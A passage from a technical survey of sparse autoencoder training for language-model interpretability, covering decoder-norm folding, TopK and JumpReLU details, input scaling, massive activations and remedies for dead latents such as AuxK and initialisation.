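$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert_2}, \qquad v_i' = \lVert w_i\rVert_2\, v_i, \qquad b_{\mathrm{enc},i}' = \lVert w_i\rVert_2\, b_{\mathrm{enc},i}, \qquad b_{\mathrm{dec}}' = b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The conversion turns a latent with a decoder norm of 10 and an activation of 0.2 into one with a decoder norm of 1 and an activation of 2. The reconstruction does not change, so the conversion needs no further training.

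A JumpReLU autoencoder also needs its thresholds converted:

$$\theta_i' = \lVert w_i\rVert_2\, \theta_i$$

Anthropic's January 2025 notes repeat the four formulas above for a JumpReLU autoencoder but omit this one, which rescales the threshold. Anyone implementing the notes has to add it, because the four formulas alone would change which latents fire. Suppose a latent has a decoder length of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.5, so it is active. Folding reduces the pre-activation to 0.75, which would switch the latent off unless its threshold were also halved to 0.5.

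### Why Anthropic changed its recipe

Anthropic rated the weighted penalty highly, but the only benefit it mentions is a lower training loss. With many latents, its old setup often produced a higher loss or left many of the latents dead or nearly identical. The new setup scaled to millions of latents without these problems.

It is unclear how much of this came from the weighted penalty, because the same update also changed the initial weights, added learning rate decay and stopped resampling dead latents, and Anthropic had not tested every decision separately. Anthropic generally adopted changes that either cut the loss by at least 1% across many settings or simplified training at about the same loss. The weighted penalty also simplifies training, since it removes the need for gradient projection and renormalisation.

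### Which activation functions still need a remedy

Any penalty that falls when activations shrink has this loophole, not just L1. With the tanh penalty at $c = 4$, reducing an activation from 0.5 to 0.05 cuts the unweighted penalty by about four fifths. Anthropic's 2025 recipe therefore includes the decoder norm in both the tanh term and the small extra loss on latents that do not fire.

Gated autoencoders are less likely to lower the L1 penalty by lengthening their decoder vectors. Longer vectors would allow smaller gate values and so a lower penalty, but the decoder learns only from the main reconstruction. The penalty does not shrink the activations used there, so training does not push the vectors to grow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fix the vectors' length at one.

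TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, and Gao and colleagues describe decoder normalisation as optional for it. Normalisation slightly lowered the squared error in their test on GPT-2 Small, with 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, so they used it in all their TopK experiments.

Norms matter to TopK because they affect which latents it selects. Suppose $k = 1$ and two latents have orthogonal decoder vectors:

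| Latent | Pre-activation | Decoder length | Contribution | Squared error if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Assuming both contributions are the right size, Q is clearly the better choice, but ordinary TopK keeps P because its pre-activation is larger. Constraining the decoder vectors to length one removes the discrepancy. So does the rule that He and colleagues used for Llama Scope, a suite of 256 autoencoders for the open model Llama-3.1-8B. They let the norms vary and select the $k$ latents with the largest values of

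$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i)\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation. The norm affects only the ranking, and a selected latent passes its ordinary activation to the decoder. In the example, P scores 0.2 and Q scores 1, so Q wins. After training, He and colleagues fold the norms away with the same formulas as Anthropic. The main text of their paper does not test this rule separately from their other changes to TopK. Zhuo and colleagues' later cross-layer method uses a similar score.

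Increasing the decoder norms doesn't lower the L0 penalty used with JumpReLU either. Each latent that fires adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, whether its activation is 2 or 0.2. If a latent's decoder vector grows tenfold and its encoder vector, bias and threshold shrink tenfold, the same latents fire, and the reconstruction and penalty stay the same.

However, training the threshold depends on scale because the straight-through estimator's window has a fixed width $\varepsilon$. After the tenfold rescaling, the pre-activations are packed ten times more closely, so about ten times as many tokens fall inside the window. The window is $\varepsilon\lVert w_i\rVert_2$ wide when measured by a latent's contribution to the reconstruction. The threshold's gradient becomes less noisy but more biased, as it would with a larger $\varepsilon$.

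A unit-norm constraint keeps this effective width the same for every latent. Without the constraint, the width can vary between latents and drift during training. In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, decoder vectors start with a norm of about 0.58, so the nominal window of 2 has an initial effective width of about 1.2. Weighting the sparsity penalty by the decoder norm does not correct this, because the window applies to raw pre-activations.

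### The evidence for each remedy

Gao and colleagues used both remedies for their ReLU baselines. On GPT-2 Small they held the decoder vectors at length one, and on GPT-4 they used Anthropic's weighted penalty. Both kinds of baseline had few dead latents, so both remedies work. But the baselines don't show which remedy is better, because the subject models were different and on GPT-4 they also replaced resampling with a gradual rise in the penalty coefficient. Their TopK experiment doesn't show this either, because it compares the constraint only with no constraint.

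Jedryszek and Crook (2026) seem to offer more direct evidence in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained ReLU autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and measured the share of latents that had a close match in a second run with a different random seed. That share rose from 3.6% to 48.3% when they constrained the decoder vectors to length one and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the constraint. Their baseline was an unconstrained decoder with an ordinary L1 penalty, which training can lower by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors. They did not compare the constraint with the weighted penalty.

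Jedryszek and Crook also point out that weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, has no effect on the decoder when every decoder vector must have length one, because the sum of the squared weights is constant. When the norms are free, the same penalty favours short decoder vectors. Adding weight decay to both recipes would therefore change them in different ways.

A brief search found no matched comparison of the two remedies. Such an experiment would need the same subject model, activations, width, $\lambda$ schedule and treatment of dead latents in every run, with no weight decay. Both autoencoders should also start as the same function, which can be done by initializing the constrained one with the other's folded weights. But the learning rate should be tuned separately for each method, since the same rate turns long and short vectors at different speeds. A third set of runs, with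 the constraint but without the gradient projection, would show how much of any difference comes from Adam.

Since the two losses are equal after folding, researchers could compare them directly throughout training. If any gap closed with more steps, one method would simply train faster. If it persisted, the methods would have converged to different solutions, and researchers could then check whether their latents differ in interpretability.

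## How to scale the inputs

A penalty coefficient tuned at one layer of a subject model can fail at another because activation norms differ between layers. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw norms can vary by several orders of magnitude across layers and sites.

If every input vector becomes $C$ times longer, the squared error grows by $C^2$. An L1 penalty grows only by $C$, so its coefficient $\lambda$ is effectively $\lambda/C$. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't grow at all, so its coefficient is effectively $\lambda/C^2$. At $C = 100$, the same $\lambda$ is 100 times weaker for L1 and 10,000 times weaker for a count. The window that trains JumpReLU thresholds has a fixed width, so its effect also depends on the input scale.

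TopK has no sparsity coefficient to retune when the input scale changes, but the scale still affects training. Adam moves each coordinate of a bias by about the learning rate per step, so 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 move it by about 6 units at most. If fitting the raw activations requires a larger change, training ends before the bias reaches the right value.

### One constant or one scale per token

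The simplest remedy is to divide the whole dataset by a single constant, as both JumpReLU recipes do. DeepMind's constant makes the mean squared norm 1. Anthropic sets the mean norm to $\sqrt{n}$ so that a given $\lambda$ has the same effect for transformers of different sizes.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI normalise each token's activation vector separately. They subtract the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divide the resulting vector by its norm, and compute reconstruction errors on the normalised vectors.

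| Practice | What the autoencoder no longer sees | How to return to raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| One constant per dataset | Nothing about individual tokens | Fold the constant into the biases and thresholds |
| Centring and unit norm per token | Each token's norm and average coordinate | Save both numbers for each token and restore them |
| Raw inputs | Nothing | No step needed |

Folding in a constant is exact. If training used $x = x_{\mathrm{raw}}/C$, Lieberum and colleagues convert the finished autoencoder with

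$$b_{\mathrm{enc}}' = C\,(b_{\mathrm{enc}} - W_{\mathrm{enc}} b_{\mathrm{dec}}), \qquad b_{\mathrm{dec}}' = C\, b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta$$

The weight matrices stay the same. The first formula also includes the subtraction of the decoder bias, so the encoder can take raw activations as input. Pre-activations and thresholds grow by the same factor, so the same latents fire, with activations $C$ times larger. With $C = 50$, for example, a threshold of 0.03 becomes 1.5.

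No fixed set of parameters can undo per-token scaling, because the factor differs for every token. Running the subject model on the reconstructions therefore requires the two numbers saved for each token. Losing this information may matter less than it seems in GPT-2, because its layers centre and rescale the stream before processing it. But the norm still has an effect, since each layer adds its output to the unscaled stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

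Anthropic's and DeepMind's constants differ by more than the factor of $\sqrt{n}$ if a few tokens have very large norms. Suppose one token in 64 has a norm of 10 and the rest have a norm of 1. The mean norm is 1.14, but the mean squared norm is 2.55. Scaling to a fixed mean squared norm makes a penalty on the number of active latents 2.55 times as strong for ordinary tokens as it would be without the large-norm token. Scaling to a fixed mean norm makes it 1.3 times as strong.

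### Tokens with very large norms

Language models commonly produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few positions, usually including the first token of a sequence. Sun and colleagues (2024) showed that these values can be nearly independent of the text and that they attract attention from later tokens. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, and it can place the excess on these tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) builds on the work of Sun and colleagues.

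If an autoencoder has the same relative error on every token, its squared error on a token is proportional to the squared norm. In a passage of 64 tokens where one token has ten times the norm of the others, that token contributes

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 63} \approx 61\%$$

of the squared error. With per-token normalisation it contributes 1/64, or 1.6%. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 imply a norm ratio nearer 40, which would raise the share from 61% to 96%.

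Because of this weighting, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the large tokens very accurately. Delisle and Tan classify GPT-2 activations with norms above 752 as large, which covers 1.4% of their data. Outside the main direction of the massive activations, the squared error on these tokens averages less than 0.05% of their squared norm. On ordinary tokens, the autoencoder leaves about 9% of the variance unexplained.

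The subject model depends heavily on the massive component, so the component is not safe to ignore even when its relative error is low. When Delisle and Tan replaced it with its average over all tokens, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. The loss was practically unchanged when they used the average for the token's position instead. GPT-2 depends on the component, but the component carries little information beyond the token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 with the overall average and was still 4.44 with the position average.

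Skipping the first token does not always remove massive activations. The table gives the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

| Subject model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
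| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Even for Llama, the result depends on the beginning-of-sequence token that normally starts each text. Without that token, the share is still 91% after dropping the first position.

### How one direction distorts an autoencoder

Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They made each autoencoder four times as wide as the residual stream, which gave between 2,048 and 32,768 latents, and set $k = 64$. They trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens, and sampled each activation about 16 times over 20,000 steps. They subtracted the dataset's mean but did not rescale the activations, so their standard autoencoders received nearly raw inputs.

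One of their findings concerns the usual measure of reconstruction. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along the first principal component. The normalised error splits into

$$E_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1 E_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,E_{\mathrm{content}}$$

where the content error covers all other directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.89% and the autoencoder reconstructs the main direction almost perfectly. Its content error of 33% therefore adds only about 0.04% to the total, and the autoencoder seems to explain 99.96% of the variance.

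Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by apparent importance, measured by how much the subject model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models, only 4–13% of the top 50 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in autoencoders trained from other random seeds, compared with 47–63% of all latents.

This happens because a TopK autoencoder can build a single direction in many ways with the same loss. Suppose an activation is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the direction. One latent aligned with $v$ can reconstruct it with an activation of $a$. Two latents whose decoder vectors lie 60° to either side of $v$ can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of $a$, because their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel. Both solutions have zero error, and the plane containing the pair is arbitrary, so another seed can find a different pair. Removing one latent of the pair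 leaves a squared error of $a^2$, as much as removing both, and three quarters of that error lies outside $v$. Each latent therefore looks very important even though it doesn't represent anything in particular.

A penalty on activation size breaks the tie, since the penalty is $2a$ for the pair and $a$ for the aligned latent. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had matches for 95–100% of their top latents in all eight models tested. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised this share from 6% to 95% and barely changed error or L0. This advantage of size penalties does not show up in comparisons of sparsity and error. But in another set of GPT-2 runs, with gradient clipping, the same L1 coefficient switched off nearly every latent.

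### The bypass and its results

Delisle and Tan's main remedy removes the direction before training and restores it afterwards. With $\mu$ for the mean activation and $v$ for the unit vector along the first principal component, the autoencoder reads

$$x_{\mathrm{rest}} = (x - \mu) - \big(v \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,v$$

and the final output adds back both $\mu$ and the removed component. This costs one extra number per token.

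| Subject model | Top latents matched, standard → bypass | Content error, standard → bypass | Reduction in delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 73.0% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% → 92.0% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% → 99.5% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% → 93.5% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 4.7% |

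Matching improves a lot, but reconstruction improves only slightly except on Qwen, probably because the main direction occupies more of Qwen's latents on ordinary tokens. On large tokens, the standard autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all used about 63 of their 64 active latents for vectors at least slightly aligned with the main direction. On ordinary tokens, the count was 1 to 3 for GPT-2 and Pythia but 27 for Qwen, so only Qwen had many latents to free up on most of its text. The bypass's extra number per token does not explain Qwen's gain, since 99% of the gain remained when the bypass autoencoder had 63 latents instead of 64.

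Much of the gain in matching also comes from how latents are ranked. Leaving latents aligned with the main direction out of the ranking gave a matching rate of 77.5–96%, with no retraining. On GPT-2, ignoring the loss at the first position alone raised the rate from 5.5% to 70%. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a latent's nonzero activations with other values it normally takes, instead of zero. With this change, GPT-2's standard autoencoder reached 83%, against 85% with the bypass. On Pythia-1.4B the gap remained wide, at 27.5% for the standard autoencoder and 95.5% with the bypass.

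Tests of usefulness gave mixed results. Delisle and Tan edited five top-ranked latents to change whether the subject model preferred "is" or "are". The edits never worked with standard rankings on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. The bypass raised the success rate to 7% on GPT-2, 37.5% on Pythia-1.4B and 2% on Qwen, and the corrected ranking alone raised it to 9%, 32% and 4%. Classifiers built on 20 latents differed by less than one percentage point in average accuracy. Automated interpretability scores for the top latents rose on GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

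It is unclear how far this carries over to large training runs. Lieberum and colleagues trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 800 times as many as in these experiments, and used up to a million latents. Doubling the width on GPT-2 left the number of latents sharing the main direction about the same, which suggests that extra width alone does not fix the problem, but no one has tried the bypass at a width of a million. Short passages also exaggerate the problem because first tokens make up a larger share of them. For a published Pythia-160M autoencoder, the content error was 8 times the total error on passages of 128 tokens, but only 1.5 times on contexts of 2,049.

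Most published autoencoders are also trained with some precaution. The median ratio of content error to total error is 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, though it reaches 1.56 in the middle of Gemma 2 9B. The median for Gemma Scope 2 is 2.1. OpenAI's ratio is low only when the error is measured after normalisation. On raw activations, the ratio for the same autoencoder is 10.9.

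### Exclude, rescale or model separately

The easiest option is to exclude the large tokens. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the start, end and padding tokens. For a chat model, they also leave out the fixed tokens that introduce the user's message, which have much larger norms and are identical in every document. This loses little if the excluded tokens carry no information about the text, but the resulting autoencoder can't reconstruct them well. When Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 without large tokens and then reconstructed every token, the normalised error was 3.5, far worse than always guessing the mean. Users therefore have to keep the original activations at the large tokens, and in models such as Qwen they need a norm cutoff to find those tokens.

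Per-token rescaling needs no cutoff and keeps every token in the data. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, centring and normalising each token made the content error slightly higher on GPT-2, slightly lower on Gemma-2-2B and much higher on Qwen (0.47, compared with 0.32 without it). But they measured the error after undoing the normalisation, which gave tokens with large norms more weight in the score than in training.

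Modelling the direction separately is most justified where the direction also takes up latents on ordinary tokens. The next table gives the content error on ordinary tokens only. Whitening, the last method in the table, rescales the principal directions to bring their variances closer to equal.

| Training method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.136 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.198 |
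| Large tokens excluded | 0.134 | 0.228 | 0.343 | 0.195 |
| Bypass, 63 latents and one extra number | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.196 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

On three of the four models the choice hardly matters, and exclusion does as well as anything else. On Qwen, exclusion gives worse results on ordinary tokens, while the bypass and whitening both help. However, whitening also raises Qwen's total error on all tokens to 2.4 times the standard value.

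To decide between these options, researchers would need to train all of them on billions of tokens, in long contexts and with at least 100,000 latents. The tests should include one subject model whose large tokens come first, such as Llama, and one whose large tokens also occur elsewhere, such as Qwen. Every method should have the same total budget per token, counting saved norms and removed components as well as latents. The most informative score would be delta loss with reconstructions at ordinary positions only and the original activations everywhere else, so that a method's treatment of large tokens could not affect its score. If the methods tied, exclusion would be the sensible default. If the bypass still led on Qwen, the main direction would be using up latents on ordinary text even at scale, and removing it would be worth the extra step.

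## Dead latents: revive them or keep them from dying

Training can leave most of a wide autoencoder's latents unused, even when the inputs are well scaled. When Gao and colleagues trained two million latents on GPT-2 Small with $k = 32$ and no countermeasures, up to 90% of them died. Dead latents waste compute because the encoder still calculates their pre-activations for every token. They also leave fewer directions for reconstructing the input, which made the squared error substantially worse in that experiment.

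In every row of the table, a latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens.

| Work | Subject model | Width | Countermeasures | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Transformers of several sizes | Up to single-digit millions | Transpose initialisation, sparsity warm-up | Under 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | The same | About 65% |
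| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | Transpose initialisation, AuxK | 7% |

### Why a silent latent stays silent

A latent gets no gradient from a token if TopK leaves it out. The same is true of a ReLU latent with a negative pre-activation, because a small change to the pre-activation leaves the activation at zero. An L1 penalty provides no gradient either, because it acts only on active latents. So if a latent is off on every token, its weights don't change.

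*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes two ways a latent can be dead. Its pre-activation may be negative on every token, or it may be positive on some tokens but never among the $k$ largest. In both cases the latent's own weights don't update, but changes elsewhere in the autoencoder can revive it. An outranked latent starts firing once the activations of the live latents above it fall far enough. A latent with only negative pre-activations can start firing only if the decoder bias changes, since the encoder subtracts that bias from every input.

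In the one-layer autoencoders of 2023, most latents of the widest dictionaries fired extremely rarely. Their encoder vectors were nearly parallel to one another, while their decoder vectors looked random. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation in which the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn anything useful. In this explanation, the latents had never found a useful decoder direction, so whenever one fired, the gradient reduced its activation and pushed most of its encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weights were on a few neurons of the subject model whose values hardly vary, where they acted as an extra negative bias.

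### How long a silence counts as death

A latent for a rare subject can look dead even though it works. If it fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table applies this to the 10-million-token window and to the 256,000-token window that Simon and colleagues used during training.

| How often the latent fires | Silent for 256,000 tokens | Silent for 10 million tokens |
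|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 8% | Practically never |
| Once in 1 million | 77% | 0.005% |
| Once in 10 million | 97% | 37% |
| Once in 100 million | 99.7% | 90% |

The window also affects training, because AuxK pulls every latent flagged as dead towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. A working latent for a very rare subject can be flagged too, and AuxK may then pull it away from that subject. Gao and colleagues note that one firing in 10 million tokens is therefore "in some sense the minimum density" for their latents, although AuxK's small weight may allow rarer ones. A longer window would protect rare latents but leave dead ones unused for longer.

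Published counts of dead latents are hard to compare because papers differ widely in how long a latent must stay silent to count as dead. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) flags a latent after 100 silent training steps on GPT-2 and after 1,000 on Mistral-7B. The number of tokens in a window of steps also depends on the batch size. A window of 1,000 steps covers 4 million tokens with batches of 4,096 tokens, but 131 million with batches of 131,072. In artificial data with few active latents, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that some apparently dead latents still fired, but too rarely to be detected within the window.

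### Resampling and ghost gradients

Resampling, the 2023 remedy, gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs with a high reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run for their GPT-2 baselines, and tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps for the ReLU ones. A dead latent learns nothing between resamplings, and one that dies after the last resampling is not revived.

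Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced at Anthropic in January 2024, act at every training step instead. The trainer computes a reconstruction from the dead latents and passes its gradient back to them. A month later, Anthropic reported that the method was a big improvement for one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

The same update described a bug in Anthropic's code that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients for a while. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Latents may therefore benefit from extra gradient before they die, which is also the idea behind the preventive methods. By April, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because less than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training without them. It had not seen either method improve the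 loss.

### AuxK step by step

AuxK is Gao and colleagues' variant of ghost gradients. Each training step works as follows:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute its error, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. For each token, keep the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply these activations by the ordinary decoder matrix, without adding the bias, to get $\hat{e}$, an estimate of the error.
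5. Add the squared error of that estimate to the main loss, with a small weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2$$

The dead latents now get the same gradients as if they were the only latents in a second autoencoder trained to reconstruct $e$. Suppose the live latents leave an error of 0.3 along some direction, and a dead latent with a decoder vector in that direction has a pre-activation of 0.1. The auxiliary error is then 0.2, and its gradient raises the latent's pre-activation. Once that pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on some token, the latent fires, is no longer flagged as dead, and trains on the main loss.

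The 512 places make a large difference in a wide autoencoder. If 90% of two million latents are dead and a batch has 131,072 tokens, each dead latent gets an auxiliary gradient from about 37 tokens per step on average, compared with about 21 tokens that each live latent trains on at $k = 32$.

Gao and colleagues chose 512 because it is a power of two close to half the number of dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and found training not very sensitive to this number or to the weight. They rescale the auxiliary error separately for each token because the error shrinks during training. The procedure adds only about 10% to the compute, since the main pass has already calculated all the pre-activations. At large scale, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). A single NaN can ruin a run, so they set the loss to zero whenever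 this happened.

Later work has adapted AuxK without changing its principle. The error $e$ depends on the live latents, so the auxiliary loss could also change them. Dalili and Mahdavi prevent this by treating $e$ as a fixed target. Zhuo and colleagues share one budget of active latents across layers. They also pool the dead latents of all layers and select the $K$ with the highest scores.

If AuxK's auxiliary path uses a ReLU, as the main encoder does, a dead latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to $\hat{e}$ and gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces this ReLU with a leaky version, which leaves positive values unchanged but lets a small signal through for negative ones. In an artificial test with latents whose pre-activations were always negative, the ordinary ReLU gave zero gradient and the leaky one did not. The test did not show that the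 latents then learn something useful.

### Starting latents where they can learn

Prevention begins with the initial weights. Suppose a latent's encoder and decoder vectors start in unrelated random directions. When the latent fires, it adds a vector $z\,w$ that has nothing to do with the input, which changes the squared error by

$$-2z\,(w \cdot e) + z^2$$

With $w$ of length one and unrelated to the error, the first term averages zero and the second increases the loss, so gradient descent lowers the activation. Initialising the encoder as the decoder's transpose avoids this. The latent then fires on inputs that point along its decoder vector, so a modest activation reduces the error from the first step. The two vectors can diverge during training. Gao and colleagues found that this initialisation also substantially reduced the error of an autoencoder with 131,072 latents.

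A sparsity warm-up protects latents during the next stage. Anthropic raised $\lambda$ slowly, over the first 5% of training in its 2024 recipe and over the whole run in its 2025 recipe, to give latents time to find a direction. Makhzani and Frey did the equivalent for TopK by gradually lowering $k$.

Lower learning rates also reduce the number of dead latents, though the evidence is informal. Gao and colleagues noticed this effect, and also saw dead latents revive when the rate decayed in a run that had not yet converged. Both of Anthropic's recipes lower the rate to zero over the last fifth of training.

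In its 2025 recipe, Anthropic also sets the encoder biases from data. It runs the untrained encoder on a sample of activations and chooses each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of tokens, where $m$ is the width. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, whatever the width. In an autoencoder with a million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of tokens, or about 330 times in a batch of 32,768. If training ends with 100 active latents per token, the average falls to about three times per batch. Every latent therefore gets plenty of gradient early on, before the rising penalty makes it fire rarely.

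### A small push for silent latents

The other addition in Anthropic's 2025 recipe is a pre-activation loss, which acts on any latent that is off. With $\pi_i$ for the pre-activation, $\theta_i$ for the threshold and $w_i$ for the decoder vector, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\lVert w_i\rVert_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times 10^{-6}$$

An active latent contributes nothing to the loss because its pre-activation is above the threshold. For an inactive latent, gradient descent raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold.

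Anthropic's notes print the formula with the latent's activation in place of $\pi_i$. As written, this formula would give the encoder no direct gradient, because a silent latent's activation is zero regardless of its pre-activation. The name of the loss suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation.

The weight has to be tiny because this loss acts on almost every token. In an autoencoder with a million latents and 100 active at a time, a typical latent fires on one token in 10,000. For each token on which the reconstruction loss trains the latent, this loss pushes its pre-activation up on about 10,000 others. At a normal weight, these pushes would overwhelm the reconstruction loss and make the latent fire constantly. Anthropic therefore advises multiplying the loss by roughly the share of tokens on which a typical latent fires.

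Its actual setting is even lower, about seven million times smaller than the default sparsity weight of 20. For a decoder vector of length one, the pushes between two firings of that typical latent add up to 0.03, while the sparsity penalty can push back by up to 80 on the one token where it fires. If a latent stays silent for 10 million tokens, the pushes add up to 30 and nothing opposes them.

The push is probably more effective than one would expect from these numbers, because the Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its typical recent size. A small gradient can therefore still move a parameter by about the learning rate if it is the only gradient that parameter receives. At Anthropic's default learning rate of 0.0002, a dead latent's bias could rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps. This holds only while the gradient stays well above the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by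 zero.

Averaged over a batch, the pre-activation loss turns a dead latent's encoder vector towards the mean activation. Unlike AuxK, it doesn't depend on what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the latent starts learning something specific only after it fires and the squared error begins to train it. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents but didn't report how many there were with and without it.

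### Latents that start out dead

Some latents are dead before the first training step. Simon and colleagues trace this to the mean of the activations. Write $\mu$ for that mean and $v_i$ for a latent's encoder vector. With the biases at zero, the pre-activation is

$$v_i \cdot x = v_i \cdot \mu + v_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. Suppose one coordinate of $x$ is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to the pre-activation on every token, so the latent always fires. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

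They measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random encoder vectors and roughly bell-shaped variation, the share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive on $N$ tokens is

$$\Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. This gives practically none at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 42% at $\gamma = 20$. TopK makes matters worse, because the latents best aligned with the mean win on every token. With 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, their approximation for TopK implies that 94% start out dead at $\gamma = 5$. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ ranked the layers by their initial death rates fairly accurately, with rank correlations of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

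Training repairs this slowly. In experiments on artificial data, outranked latents revived within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK. Latents with only negative pre-activations revived as the decoder bias approached the mean, but never revived when Simon and colleagues froze the bias. At $\gamma = 30$ or more, the bias had covered only 50–70% of the distance to the mean after two million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

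AuxK helped at moderate $\gamma$ by keeping latents from dying, rather than by rescuing those that started out with negative pre-activations. As live latents lower their activations during training, some drop below zero and die. AuxK reduces these deaths by giving the outranked latents a gradient while their pre-activations are still positive.

The remedy is to start the decoder bias at the centre of the data, which removes the constant term from the beginning. On ESM3, a protein model, this cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. It was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance. After training, 58% of latents were still dead, and the researchers had to whiten the activations.

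Language models rarely need centring. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, and centring changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia. The deaths in the widest language-model autoencoders must have other causes, such as the penalty or the number of latents competing to be among the few that activate.

### Whether revival or prevention does the work

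Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and the transpose initialisation. In their ablation on GPT-2 Small with two million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell in runs that used one or both. However, their baselines, which used resampling instead of AuxK, ended with no more dead latents than TopK. These baselines had far fewer than two million latents. Their encoder vectors also started parallel to their decoder vectors, so the initialisation may have contributed as much as resampling to their low counts.

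Anthropic's results suggest that initialisation and warm-up are enough for autoencoders with up to a few million latents, where they kept deaths under 1%. They did not do so in the 34-million-latent autoencoder, which used the same kind of recipe. OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder was about half as wide and added AuxK, and a far smaller share of its latents died. But the two runs also differ in subject model, activation function and training length, so comparing them cannot isolate AuxK's contribution.

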